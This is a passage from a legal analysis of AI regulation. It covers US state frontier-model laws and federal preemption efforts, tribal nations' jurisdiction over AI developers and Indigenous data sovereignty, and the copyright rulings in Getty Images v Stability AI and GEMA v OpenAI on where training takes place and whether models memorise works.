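Whether California has changed what developers do elsewhere is harder to establish. No major developer has announced a separate model for California, but the leading companies' safety frameworks already covered all their markets before the law existed. The law added a legal duty to follow them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. If such complaints lead a developer to delay a release or add safeguards, users outside California will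 benefit too, but there is no clear example of this yet.

### Do the state laws conflict?

The three frontier laws mostly require developers to do similar things more than once, although opponents of state regulation describe a "patchwork" that no company can reasonably follow. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines, except in an emergency that California requires it to report sooner. Completing the audit Illinois requires does not violate California law. In June, two members of Congress drafted a federal bill whose scope IAPP called "remarkably similar" to that of all three laws, which suggests that the laws do not contradict one another.

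California and Colorado differ more in their rules on automated decisions. California's regulations take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the main differences.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data | Organisations of any size, including non-profits |
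| Which systems count | Those that make the decision without real human involvement | Those whose output has more than a trivial effect on the decision |
| Which decisions | Finance, housing, education, jobs, healthcare | The same, plus insurance and essential government services |
| Notice beforehand | Detailed, by the time the business collects the data | Short; a prominent public notice can be enough |
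| Afterwards | Explanation on request | Explanation after a bad outcome, and a chance to correct data |
| Alternative to the machine | In most cases, an opt-out or a human appeal | Human review after a bad outcome |

An employer that screens applicants in both states can give everyone California's longer notice, Colorado's explanation and access to a human reviewer. This costs more than following one law, but neither state forbids what the other requires. The greater risk is assuming that a solution for one state works in the other. If a manager with real authority reviews every recommendation, the system falls outside California's rules, but Colorado's may still cover it.

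The burden of cumulative rules is real but poorly measured. The Chamber complained that Colorado had published no figures for the cost of its rules. Small companies probably suffer most under Colorado's law, which does not exempt them, while the frontier laws put most of their duties on a handful of very large developers. Calling both situations a "patchwork" makes the case against the frontier laws look stronger than it is.

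### The campaign in Congress

Congress could settle much of this with an express preemption clause. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senators tried to save it by making it a condition for broadband money, then voted 99–1 to remove it. In November Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump backed the idea on social media. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) used the first defeat to argue against a second attempt. The second attempt also failed, and the executive order followed within weeks.

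On 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a federal law. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also wanted to bar states from penalising developers when other people use their models illegally. But it would have let states enforce general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated abuse images. Colorado has since passed a chatbot law with safeguards for children and teenagers, a subject on which states have less reason to fear a federal challenge.

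On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from legislating on how AI systems are built for three years, but let them regulate the use of those systems within their borders, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large developers would have faced federal duties, including twice-yearly audits. This was a more serious offer than the 2025 moratorium, which included nothing to replace the state laws.

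DLA Piper thought in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt all three existing frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading seems safer, since those laws mainly regulate developers and the draft reserved that subject for Congress. Critics also objected that the federal standard would be a ceiling rather than a floor, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

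In July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. That maximum is far higher than any of the state penalties, and no state has given itself a comparable power over frontier models.

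Trahan went further after the Democrats won the November elections. Her outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. The new Congress meets in January, and Trump can still veto what it passes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

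### One national rule or many

The best argument for a single national rule is democratic. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, the strictest large state in effect decides for the whole country, and people in Texas cannot vote for California's legislature. The pork producers lost in court with this kind of argument, but Congress is free to accept it. A national regulator could also see classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks and act against a model in all states at once. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, adds the usual business case that developers need clear and uniform rules.

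Some supporters of federal legislation worry more about the federal government than about the states. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, criticises the use of old legal powers of doubtful validity against a frontier developer without due process. It favours passing an amended version of the June draft. A federal statute would define what officials may do and let the company challenge them in court, a right that no state law can provide against a federal agency.

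These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but they do little to justify blocking state laws before one exists. For now, removing SB 53 would leave most developers with only voluntary promises and European rules. Uniformity also does harm if the national rule is wrong or soon out of date. Three years is a long time in this field, and Congress has been slow to write a first rule and may be slow to correct it.

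Supporters of state regulation say that states can try different rules and copy those that work. Colorado is a poor example of this, though often cited, because its first law never took effect and nobody learned whether it reduced discrimination. Colorado tested only whether the law could survive politically. The frontier laws offer a somewhat better experiment, because officials can compare the reports that California and New York receive. The comparison will still be rough. If one state's audit rule makes a model safer, the model is safer in every state, so no state can serve as a control.

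Experiments work better for uses of AI that a business can vary by state. An insurer can explain its decisions in Colorado and not in Wyoming, and researchers can check whether people in Colorado correct more errors. This favours the division in the June draft, under which states regulate how AI is used and Congress regulates how it is built. But critics of the draft say that building matters most for safety, and a state that can regulate only use may have to wait to act until a dangerous model is already available.

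Floor preemption would be a reasonable compromise, because states could still act if the federal rule proved too weak. Developers would get less uniformity than they want, but they would know the minimum that applies everywhere. Some disputes would also move to court, where a judge might have to decide whether a state law requiring faster incident reports but no audits is more or less protective than a federal law requiring slower reports and annual audits.

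## Tribal nations and their authority over outside companies

California can regulate a chatbot that its residents use, wherever the company behind it is based. A tribal nation with a reservation in California often cannot, because the US Supreme Court has limited tribes' authority over people and companies that are not members. A tribe's authority over an outside company depends mainly on whether the conduct happened on the tribe's land and whether the company chose to deal with the tribe. Both are hard to show when a developer uses a distant data centre to train a model on web pages, but much easier when a tribal clinic buys the system.

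### Powers older than the Constitution

The United States recognises more than 570 tribal nations. They governed themselves before the country existed, so American law treats their sovereignty as inherent rather than granted by the federal government. They pass laws and run courts, police forces and hospitals. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

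Congress can restrict or abolish tribal powers by statute, an authority courts call plenary power. It can also restore them. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a tribe could not prosecute members of other tribes, and Congress soon reversed that result. Congress could likewise give tribes authority over AI companies, but it has not done so.

State law generally does not apply to tribal members on their own reservation unless Congress allows it. States can regulate outsiders there more often, though courts first consider whether federal law or tribal self-government prevents it. California's law on frontier models avoids the problem because it regulates the developer, not the people who use the model. It was less clear whether Montana could enforce its 2023 TikTok ban on the state's seven reservations. The bill covered the whole territory of the state, as KickingWoman and Wagner reported,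 but a federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect, so the question was never settled.

### The *Montana* rule

The main limit on tribal power over outsiders comes from *Montana v. United States* (1981). The Crow Tribe wanted to stop nonmembers from hunting and fishing on reservation land that non-Indians owned outright. Many reservations contain such "fee land" because, from 1887, the federal government divided tribal land into private plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the tribe, holding that tribes generally have no civil authority over nonmembers on fee land, with two exceptions.

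The Department of Justice's *Montana v. US* reproduces wording under which a tribe may regulate nonmembers who enter "consensual relationships with the tribe or its members", for example through contracts or leases. The tribe may also regulate conduct that "threatens or has some direct effect on" its political integrity, economic security, or health and welfare.

The Supreme Court has read the exceptions narrowly, though a loose reading would cover most harm to a tribe. In *Strate v. A-1 Contractors* (1997), a contractor's truck hit a car on a state highway through a North Dakota reservation. The contractor was working on a tribal building at the time, but the crash had nothing to do with the agreement for that work, so the first exception did not apply. The court did not think the danger that careless driving poses to people on a reservation was enough to meet the second. It also held that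 a tribal court can hear a claim against a nonmember only if the tribe could have regulated the conduct.

*Plains Commerce Bank v. Long Family Land & Cattle* (2008) made the test harder to meet. A bank based outside the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation sold fee land inside it to nonmembers, on better terms than it had offered a ranching family who belonged to the tribe. A tribal jury found discrimination and awarded the family $750,000. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the tribal court had no jurisdiction over that claim. The bank had done business with the family for years, but the majority concluded that this did not amount to agreeing to let the tribe regulate the bank's land sales. The majority also said that conduct under the second exception must not only injure the tribe but "imperil the subsistence" of the community.

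The Supreme Court returned to the first exception in a case about a Dollar General shop on land held for the Mississippi Choctaw. A 13-year-old member of the tribe on a job-training placement there said the manager had sexually abused him, and his family sued the company in tribal court. A federal appeals court allowed the suit because the company had agreed to take part in the training program. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2016, which left that ruling in place but set no precedent for other courts. Companies can therefore still argue that doing business with a tribe doesn't mean they have consented to be sued in its courts.

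A company that objects to a tribal court's jurisdiction must usually argue the point in that court, and on appeal within the tribal system, before asking a federal court to intervene. This duty to exhaust tribal remedies comes from two Supreme Court decisions of the 1980s. Pommersheim's *The Crucible of Sovereignty* describes them as making tribal courts the primary forum for civil disputes on the reservation. Exhaustion can take years, and it lets tribal judges interpret their own law and establish the facts. A company can skip it in only a few situations, most importantly when the tribal court plainly lacks jurisdiction.

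### Crazy Horse on a beer label

The closest precedent for AI is a dispute over The Original Crazy Horse Malt Liquor, which brewers sold in the 1990s. Crazy Horse, or Tasunke Witko, was an Oglala Sioux leader who opposed his people's use of alcohol and died in 1877. Congress banned the Crazy Horse name on alcohol labels in 1992, but a federal court found the ban unconstitutional on free-speech grounds the next year. A descendant, Seth Big Crow, then sued the companies in the Rosebud Sioux Tribal Court in South Dakota on behalf of Crazy Horse's estate. He alleged defamation, misuse of the name and infliction of emotional distress.

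The Eighth Circuit's *Hornell Brewing Co. v. the Rosebud Sioux Tribal Court* (1998) recounts that the first tribal judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The tribe's supreme court revived it, partly because the label referred to the Black Hills and "Proud Indian Nations" and so, in its view, directed the product at the reservation. It also reasoned that the brewers met *Montana*'s first exception because they had failed to seek the estate's consent. Nobody defended that argument in the federal appeal, and it would allow a lack of consent to satisfy a test based on agreement.

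The federal appeals court ruled for the brewers, who did not make, sell or distribute the drink on the reservation or anywhere else in South Dakota. The judges found no case in which a tribal court had gained power over activity outside a reservation, and they held that a tribe's cultural interest in such activity was not enough. They also considered the brewers' sales of other drinks on the reservation irrelevant, because the estate was not complaining about those.

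The tribal court had pointed out that members could see advertising for the drink on the internet. The judges called this argument "specious" and compared the internet to national broadcasting over airwaves that the tribe does not own. They thought the tribal court so clearly lacked jurisdiction that the brewers did not have to exhaust tribal remedies.

The estate could still bring its claims in a federal district court, and the judges did not decide whether those claims had merit. In 2001 the Stroh brewing company, which had taken over one of the defendants, settled and apologised. It gave the family blankets, tobacco and seven horses.

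*Hornell* binds federal courts only in the seven states of the Eighth Circuit, which include the Dakotas but not Arizona, Oklahoma or California. It also dates from when websites mostly displayed information and did not converse with visitors. But the Supreme Court has since become stricter about tribal jurisdiction, so the decision's main point about conduct outside the reservation would probably persuade judges elsewhere.

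### How the rule might apply to AI

No court has ruled on a tribal nation's authority over an AI developer. Applying these precedents to one is therefore analysis, not settled law.

Suppose a Californian developer copies recordings of elders from a tribal college's public website and uses them to train a speech model in Texas. The tribal court would probably lack jurisdiction. The training happened in Texas, and computers there probably did the copying too, though the tribe's case would be slightly stronger if the college's own server were on the reservation. Opening a public web page is weak evidence of an agreement, unless the developer accepted terms of use before downloading. The tribe could argue that losing control of its language and stories threatens its welfare, but *Hornell* treats that as a cultural interest in outside conduct, and *Plains Commerce* requires a threat to the community's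 survival. It would not matter if the developer also had paying customers on the reservation, just as the brewers' sales of other drinks there did not matter in *Hornell*.

Ulbricht, who interviewed members and employees of California's Yurok Tribe, argues that tribes can meet both *Montana* exceptions when their data is at issue. To address the problem of location, she uses the test from *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which California's courts could hear a libel claim against journalists in Florida because they had aimed their article at a Californian. By the same reasoning, a developer that deliberately collected one tribe's language would have aimed its conduct at that tribe. The proposal suits online conduct better than the Eighth Circuit's comparison with airwaves. But the *Calder* test determines only whether a court may summon a particular defendant, and *Montana* separately limits what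 a tribe may govern at all. The Rosebud supreme court had found enough contacts to summon the brewers and still lost under *Montana*. Federal judges would have to apply the *Calder* test to a new question, and they have shown little interest in widening tribal power.

A chatbot that members use at home is a harder case to decide. Unlike the brewers, the company supplies its service on the reservation, and its terms of service are a contract with each user. If a member followed the chatbot's dangerous medical advice and sued in tribal court, the claim would arise directly from that relationship. The company would reply that it had agreed to serve an individual under California law and never consented to tribal law. Because the answer is uncertain, a federal judge might well make the company argue the point in tribal court first. A tribe that tried to regulate the chatbot's design for everyone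 would have a weaker case, because the company made its design decisions outside the reservation and they affect millions of people with no connection to the tribe.

A tribe has the strongest case for jurisdiction when its own clinic, on tribal land, buys a system to write up patients' visits. The vendor has a contract with the tribe, and a claim that it misused the recordings would arise from that contract. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states let the Suquamish tribal court in Washington hear a claim against an insurer that had never been physically present on the reservation, because it had insured tribal property there. A software vendor that works remotely seems to be in much the same position. The tribe's jurisdiction would still cover only the vendor's dealings with the clinic. If the vendor built its product on another company's model, the tribe would have no agreement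 with that developer unless the contract required the vendor to obtain one.

### Getting by contract what a tribe cannot impose

*Proactive Solutions in Implementing Tribal Digital Sovereignty*, by Leeds, Phillips and Bledsoe Downes, offers model terms for such a purchase. Under its health contract, the tribe owns all data the system collects or produces, including statistics and predictions derived from patients' records. The vendor may not use any of this data to improve its products without a separate agreement. When the contract ends, the vendor must return the data in a usable format within 30 days and certify within 45 days that it has destroyed every copy. The tribe may audit the vendor every quarter.

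Deletion clauses are hard to apply to AI because destroying the recordings does not remove what a model learned from them. A tribe therefore gets more protection from banning training than from a right to deletion afterwards.

The choice of court matters as much as ownership. Standard vendor contracts often name Delaware or California, and a tribe that signs one may lose the right to use its own court. Leeds and her co-authors recommend that tribes insist on tribal law and grant a limited waiver of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a tribe without its consent or Congress's. Without some waiver, the vendor could not enforce the tribe's obligations and might refuse to sign. Leeds and her co-authors expect vendors to accept tribal law if tribes insist, but the case they cite is weak support because it concerned a roofing contract in which a tribe gave up its immunity by agreeing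 to arbitration. A tribe buying software for one clinic may have little leverage over a large supplier, which is a reason for several tribes to negotiate together.

A tribal court's judgment under a contract can still be hard to collect. The Rosebud tribal court entered a judgment in 2007 against a casino management company for breaking its contract with the tribe, according to a brief by the tribe's lawyer (Hanna, 2013). The tribe then pursued the company's owner, Charles Colombe, personally, and he challenged the tribal court's jurisdiction in federal court. Eight years after the first judgment, a South Dakota court agreed to honour a later tribal order in the dispute, and Colombe's estate appealed. Most states treat tribal judgments more like foreign judgments than like those of another state, and decide for themselves whether to recognise them. A vendor's assets are usually off the reservation,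 so a tribe may prefer a contract that lets it enforce an award directly in state or federal court.

Leeds and her co-authors also want tribes to pass digital codes. A code might apply to any company that collects data from 25 or more citizens, does over $50,000 of online business a year in the territory, or stores government data. They warn that courts may treat a tribe's silence as giving up its authority, and cite *Atkinson Trading Co. v. Shirley* (2001), in which the Supreme Court refused to let the Navajo Nation tax guests at a hotel on fee land even though the Nation had an explicit tax law. A tribe cannot use a code to give itself authority it lacks under *Montana*, so the threshold of 25 citizens would be vulnerable to challenge if the company had no other link to the tribe. Codes are more useful as advance notice of what companies accept when they sign a contract.

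### Permission to study and permission to build

Tribes can also set conditions on outsiders' access. The Navajo Nation, for example, requires researchers working on its land to get approval from its own review board. A permit can forbid reuse of the recordings or blood samples that a researcher collects.

The Havasupai Tribe's experience in Arizona shows why such conditions matter. Its members gave blood to Arizona State University in the 1990s for diabetes research, and later learned that scientists had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The tribe and its members sued in Arizona's courts. In 2010 the university's governing board paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the samples. People who made recordings for a language class would have a similar complaint if a company trained a model on the recordings, and a written permit would make that complaint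 easier to prove.

Control of land gives tribes their most reliable power over the AI industry, because they can usually refuse to let outsiders build on it. The Navajo legislative record and the list in *UN Seeks Indigenous Input on Who Controls Food Knowledge*, from the Native American law blog Turtle Talk, show that tribes have used this power in different ways.

| Nation | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|
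| Muscogee (Creek) Nation | Rejected a data centre on a ranch that supplies the tribe's food | November 2025 |
| Seminole Nation of Oklahoma | Moratorium on generative AI and large data-centre development | March 2026 |
| Colusa Indian Community, California | Partnership to build an AI campus, with over 100 megawatts of power planned | March 2026 |
| Cherokee Nation | Ban on the largest data centres on tribally owned and trust land | August 2026 |
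| Navajo Nation | Bill to lease land to the tribal utility for an energy park that could include data centres | November 2026 |

The Seminole council voted 24–0 for a moratorium on data-centre construction and barred discussions with developers while it is in effect, according to Native News Online's *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands*. The moratorium does not stop a company elsewhere from offering a chatbot to Seminole citizens.

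The Quinault Nation in Washington State is building the station on its coastline where an Amazon cable to Japan will come ashore, planned for 2029. Turtle Talk reports that the tribe remains the sole owner of the company building the station and has kept authority over major contracts. Amazon needs a place to land the cable, so the tribe, as a supplier, could negotiate from a stronger position than a clinic buying standard software.

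### Indigenous data sovereignty

Many Indigenous peoples claim a right, called Indigenous data sovereignty, to govern information about themselves, their lands and their knowledge, whoever holds it. This claim is broader than privacy law, which mainly protects identifiable individuals. For example, a community may believe that a collection of its traditional stories belongs to all its members, even if the stories contain no personal data.

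The best-known statement of the idea is the CARE Principles, which an international network of Indigenous researchers and advocates published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A developer following the principles would ask the community before training on its language, explain how the data would be used and share the benefits. But the principles are not binding by themselves, and Leeds and colleagues point out that a vendor can claim to follow them while extracting tribal data for profit.

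Sill (2026), in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, describes a gap between legal authority and practical control, because agencies, platforms and cloud companies hold the data. He argues that courts and officials should also use the CARE principles as evidence of Indigenous norms when they interpret laws and contracts. A judge could accept this evidence when a contract term is unclear, but the principles would not give a tribal court power over a company that never signed an agreement.

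Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has turned the same ideas into a licence. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences. It collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to build a speech-recognition system. It describes itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, lets others use the data only with permission and for purposes that benefit Māori. Te Hiku turned down companies that wanted to buy the recordings.

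This licence legally binds anyone who accepts it, and Te Hiku can refuse access to everyone else, but it cannot control Māori speech that a company finds elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model it released in 2022, on web audio that included more than 1,300 hours it classified as Māori, and did not say whose recordings they were. Te Hiku criticised this as a new form of colonisation. Without a contract, an objector would have to rely on copyright, which protects particular recordings and texts but not a language, or on another general law.

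Some governments have bound themselves to part of the idea of Indigenous data sovereignty. Arizona's health department adopted a policy on it that took effect on 1 April 2026. The policy covers the department's staff and contractors who handle its data, according to the Native Nations Institute's *ADHS and Tribal Nations Advance Indigenous Data Sovereignty Policy*. This gives a tribe some influence over data that it does not hold and that its own courts might be unable to reach.

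### Tribal AI policies so far

Tribes have also begun by regulating their own governments' use of AI. In August 2025 the Cherokee Nation signed an AI policy that approves uses such as drafting messages and writing code, but prohibits AI use without a quality review. Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy* reports that projects involving the Cherokee language need additional backing. Hoskin (2025), the nation's principal chief, explained in *Cherokee Nation prepares for the future* that the policy applies to employees and contractors. An AI developer has to consider the policy only if it wants the Cherokee Nation's business.

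As of September 2025, Fitzpatrick knew of no tribe that had passed a law regulating the risks of AI (*Tribal Nations and AI Governance*, 2025). Her research centre still knew of none two months later. In July 2026, Navajo delegate Andy Nez introduced a bill to adopt an AI policy statement and set up a working group (Navajo Nation Council, *An Action Relating to the Naabik’íyáti’ Committee*, 2026). The bill apparently passed, because by November delegates were considering whom to appoint to the group (Navajo Nation Council, *Legislation 2026*, 2026). Such a policy statement can guide purchasing and later laws, but it is not yet a law that developers must follow.

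### Suing in someone else's court

Tribes can avoid the *Montana* problem by suing in state or federal court, where the defendant's lack of tribal membership does not matter. The Spirit Lake Tribe in North Dakota and the Menominee Tribe in Wisconsin did this in 2024 when they sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat in Los Angeles, alleging that addictive features contribute to suicides among Native teenagers (Brewer, Hadero and Chen, *Two tribal nations sue social media companies over Native youth suicides*). A judgment there would be far easier to collect than one from a tribal court, because several of the companies are based in California. The drawback is that judges outside the tribe decide the case under California or federal law.

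As of early December 2026, no tribe appears to have sued an AI developer over training or a chatbot. The closest cases concern a data centre and trade secrets. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation in New York went to court in 2025 over the environmental review of a 900,000-square-foot data centre planned a mile from its reservation, according to *Tribes confront resource-intensive drive of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An Alaskan tribal corporation is suing a consultant in Colorado for allegedly misusing its trade secrets. Law360's *Tlingit Haida Tribal Business Corporation v. Combs et al* (2026) reports that the judge narrowed two of the corporation's claims in June 2026. Trade secret law could help a tribe whose vendor leaked confidential recordings into a training set, but not one whose recordings were already public.

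### The lenders who borrowed immunity

Tribal immunity also protects businesses that are genuinely part of a tribe, including their commercial activity outside the reservation. The Supreme Court confirmed this 5–4 in *Michigan v. Bay Mills Indian Community* (2014). Online lenders were already relying on this immunity. In a typical arrangement, an outside financier supplied the money and ran the business, while a tribe lent its name and received a small share of the revenue. The lender charged annual interest of several hundred percent to people in states that prohibited such rates. When borrowers or state officials objected, the lender claimed that only tribal law applied and that nobody could sue it.

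Courts gradually weakened this defence. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a lender claiming tribal immunity must prove it is an arm of the tribe. Judges there look at how and why the business was created, whether the tribe intended to share its immunity, who controls the business and where the money goes. The tribes in that case received about 1% of the revenue. Other judges struck down loan contracts that forced borrowers into arbitration under tribal law alone.

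Immunity also does not exempt a business from the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court let Vermont borrowers seek an order against a tribal lender's officials, because the tribe's immunity from suit does not let its officers keep breaking state law outside tribal land. Immunity did not protect the outside partners either. Scott Tucker, who ran a payday-lending business in the names of several tribes, was sentenced in 2018 to more than 16 years in prison.

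But the defence succeeded in another appeals court in 2019, which found that a lender belonging to a Michigan tribe was an arm of that tribe and could not be sued for damages. Borrowers continued their case against the outside businessman who had helped set up the lender.

In 2017 the drug company Allergan tried a version of the scheme with patents. It transferred the patents on an eye medicine to the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe and licensed them back, so that the tribe's immunity would block a challenge at the patent office. The tribe received $13.75 million upfront and could receive up to $15 million a year. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that tribal immunity did not apply to such challenges.

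### Could an AI company do the same?

A developer could transfer a model to a tribal company and claim that nobody can sue over what the model does. For that claim to have a serious chance, the developer would have to give the tribe real control and much of the profit, which a large developer would be very unlikely to do. The outside engineers, investors and cloud providers could still be sued. States could seek court orders against the officials in charge, and the federal government can sue tribes directly. Foreign regulators could still block the service. A small company with one risky product, such as a nudification app, might try the scheme if it cared more about avoiding damages claims for a few years than about building a lasting business.

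Data-centre companies have a more realistic reason to work with tribes. States generally cannot apply their zoning rules to land that the federal government holds in trust for a tribe, so a project there may avoid a hostile county board. But an outside tenant would not share the tribe's immunity. Federal environmental law still applies, many leases need federal approval, and a state may be able to tax the tenant. The tenant would also operate on tribal land under an agreement with the tribe, and a tribe's own authority over outsiders is strongest in that situation.

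## Getty Images v Stability AI and the place of training

When a company trains a model on a tribe's recordings without a contract, the tribe may have to rely on copyright. But each country's copyright law covers only copying done there, and developers often train abroad. In November 2025 Getty Images, an American photo agency, lost its copyright claim in London against Stability AI, a British developer that had trained its image generator outside the UK. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because it found copies of German song lyrics inside the company's models and in ChatGPT's answers.

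### Many copyrights in one photograph

A photographer owns a separate copyright in a picture in almost every country, each with its own duration and exceptions. The Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty that nearly every country has joined, requires members to protect foreign authors as they protect their own. The extent of that protection depends on the law of the country where the author claims it. The EU's Rome II Regulation has a similar choice-of-law rule, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. An American who sues over copying in Germany therefore relies on German copyright law.

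A work can be free to publish in one country while still under copyright in another. Anyone may publish Anne Frank's original manuscripts in Belgium, but Dutch copyright in parts of them lasts until 2037. An online scholarly edition therefore blocks access from the Netherlands. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* (Rosati, 2026) discusses the resulting lawsuit over whether such a block is enough when Dutch readers can use a VPN.

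Training a model involves copying works. The developer downloads them, stores and cleans them, and loads them into memory in batches to adjust the model's weights. This copying takes place where the computers are, so if they are in Texas, American law governs it, even if the author and the users are British.

Suing in London would not change the governing law. In a 2011 dispute over *Star Wars* stormtrooper helmets, the UK Supreme Court held that English judges may hear claims under American copyright law. They must then apply the American rules, including the exceptions that might excuse the copying.

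### Why Getty dropped the training claim

Getty sued in January 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its photographs and captions to train Stable Diffusion. The court had jurisdiction over Stability, a London company. But British copyright gives owners an exclusive right to copy their works only "in the United Kingdom", and by the end of the trial in June 2025 Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty abandoned the training claim, which also ended a related claim over its database. According to its developers, an early version of Stable Diffusion was trained on Amazon's servers in the eastern United States.

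Getty also dropped its copyright claim over the pictures that the model generated, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed examples.

The judge, Joanna Smith, did not decide whether training infringes British copyright. She later had wording added to the court's order to make this clear, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Britain's exception for computerised analysis of texts and data covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial model in Britain without licences would still run a serious legal risk.

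### Can a model be an "infringing copy"?

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. British law also forbids people to import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". This is called secondary infringement, and it usually involves goods such as pirated DVDs from abroad. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

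Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because making the model required copying the photographs, which would have infringed copyright if done in Britain, and because people in Britain could download the weights. If Getty is right, a developer cannot avoid British copyright by training a model elsewhere and then releasing the weights in Britain.

The judge accepted part of the argument, holding that an "article" can be intangible, so files of model weights could qualify. But an infringing copy must be a copy. Although Getty's photographs had influenced Stable Diffusion's weights, the weights had never contained or stored them on the evidence before her, as *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports.

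Her reading seems more natural. If a historian unlawfully photocopies library books and then writes a new book from the notes, few people would call the new book an infringing copy, even though the historian could not have written it without the photocopies. Getty can reply that the statutory test concerns how the article was made and does not expressly require it to contain the work. Parliament also wrote the rule to stop people from profiting in the UK from copying done abroad, which is roughly what Getty accuses Stability of.

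Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* quotes her as calling this a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Tobitt (2025) reports that she also mentioned "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). No judgment appears to have followed by early December.

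The appeal concerns only the meaning of "infringing copy". The law firm Burges Salmon notes that Getty did not claim at trial that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its works, so the judges must decide whether a model can be an infringing copy without storing any. Even if Getty wins, the ruling would mainly affect models that people download, because a developer that keeps its weights on foreign servers and sends only outputs to Britain could argue that it has not imported the model.

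### The watermarks

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had learned to add imitations of Getty's watermarks to their pictures. According to CMS, the court found infringement in isolated examples involving the iStock mark and, for one version, the Getty Images mark. Getty's broader claim that Stability had damaged the reputation of its marks failed. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal the findings against it, but the company could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

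The place of training did not prevent Getty's trade mark claim, because the claim concerned the use of Getty's marks on pictures supplied to people in Britain. But a trade mark protects a sign that identifies a product's supplier, so trade mark law will rarely help when a generator imitates a photographer's style without adding a watermark.

Newton notes in *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* that Getty is also suing in California. Getty can challenge the training itself there, under the law of the country where the training took place, but Stability can rely on the American defence of fair use.

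### Lyrics inside the model

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT produced large parts of them in response to simple requests, without searching the web. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorised the lyrics.

OpenAI argued that its models learn only statistical patterns and do not store particular texts. The judges replied that the form of storage does not matter. If a simple prompt can reproduce a text, they reasoned, the model contains a copy of it, even if that copy is spread across many numbers. They found the matches too long to be explained by coincidence. The court also found that the answers infringed copyright and held OpenAI responsible for them, not the users who typed the requests.

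OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts and data. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a company makes while preparing a training set, because they serve the analysis. But it found that the exception does not cover a song that remains in the finished model, because keeping it there goes beyond analysis and damages the songwriter's market.

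The rulings in Munich and London differ partly because GEMA set out to prove that the models contained the lyrics, while Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Models also memorise some works much more readily than others. The words of a famous song appear on hundreds of websites, so they may occur many times in the training data, while a stock photograph may occur only once. A photographer could therefore struggle to win a similar case even under German law.

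Under the Munich approach, a developer can break German law in two ways, no matter where it trained the model. It copies every memorised song if it stores the weights on a server in Germany. It also supplies the lyrics to users in Germany when its chatbot recites them, even if the weights are in Texas. Developers can avoid the second violation more easily, by filtering answers for German users. Removing a song from the weights is much harder, and the surest method is to retrain the model without it. The ruling was open to appeal and does not bind courts elsewhere.

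### Hungarian news in Google's answers

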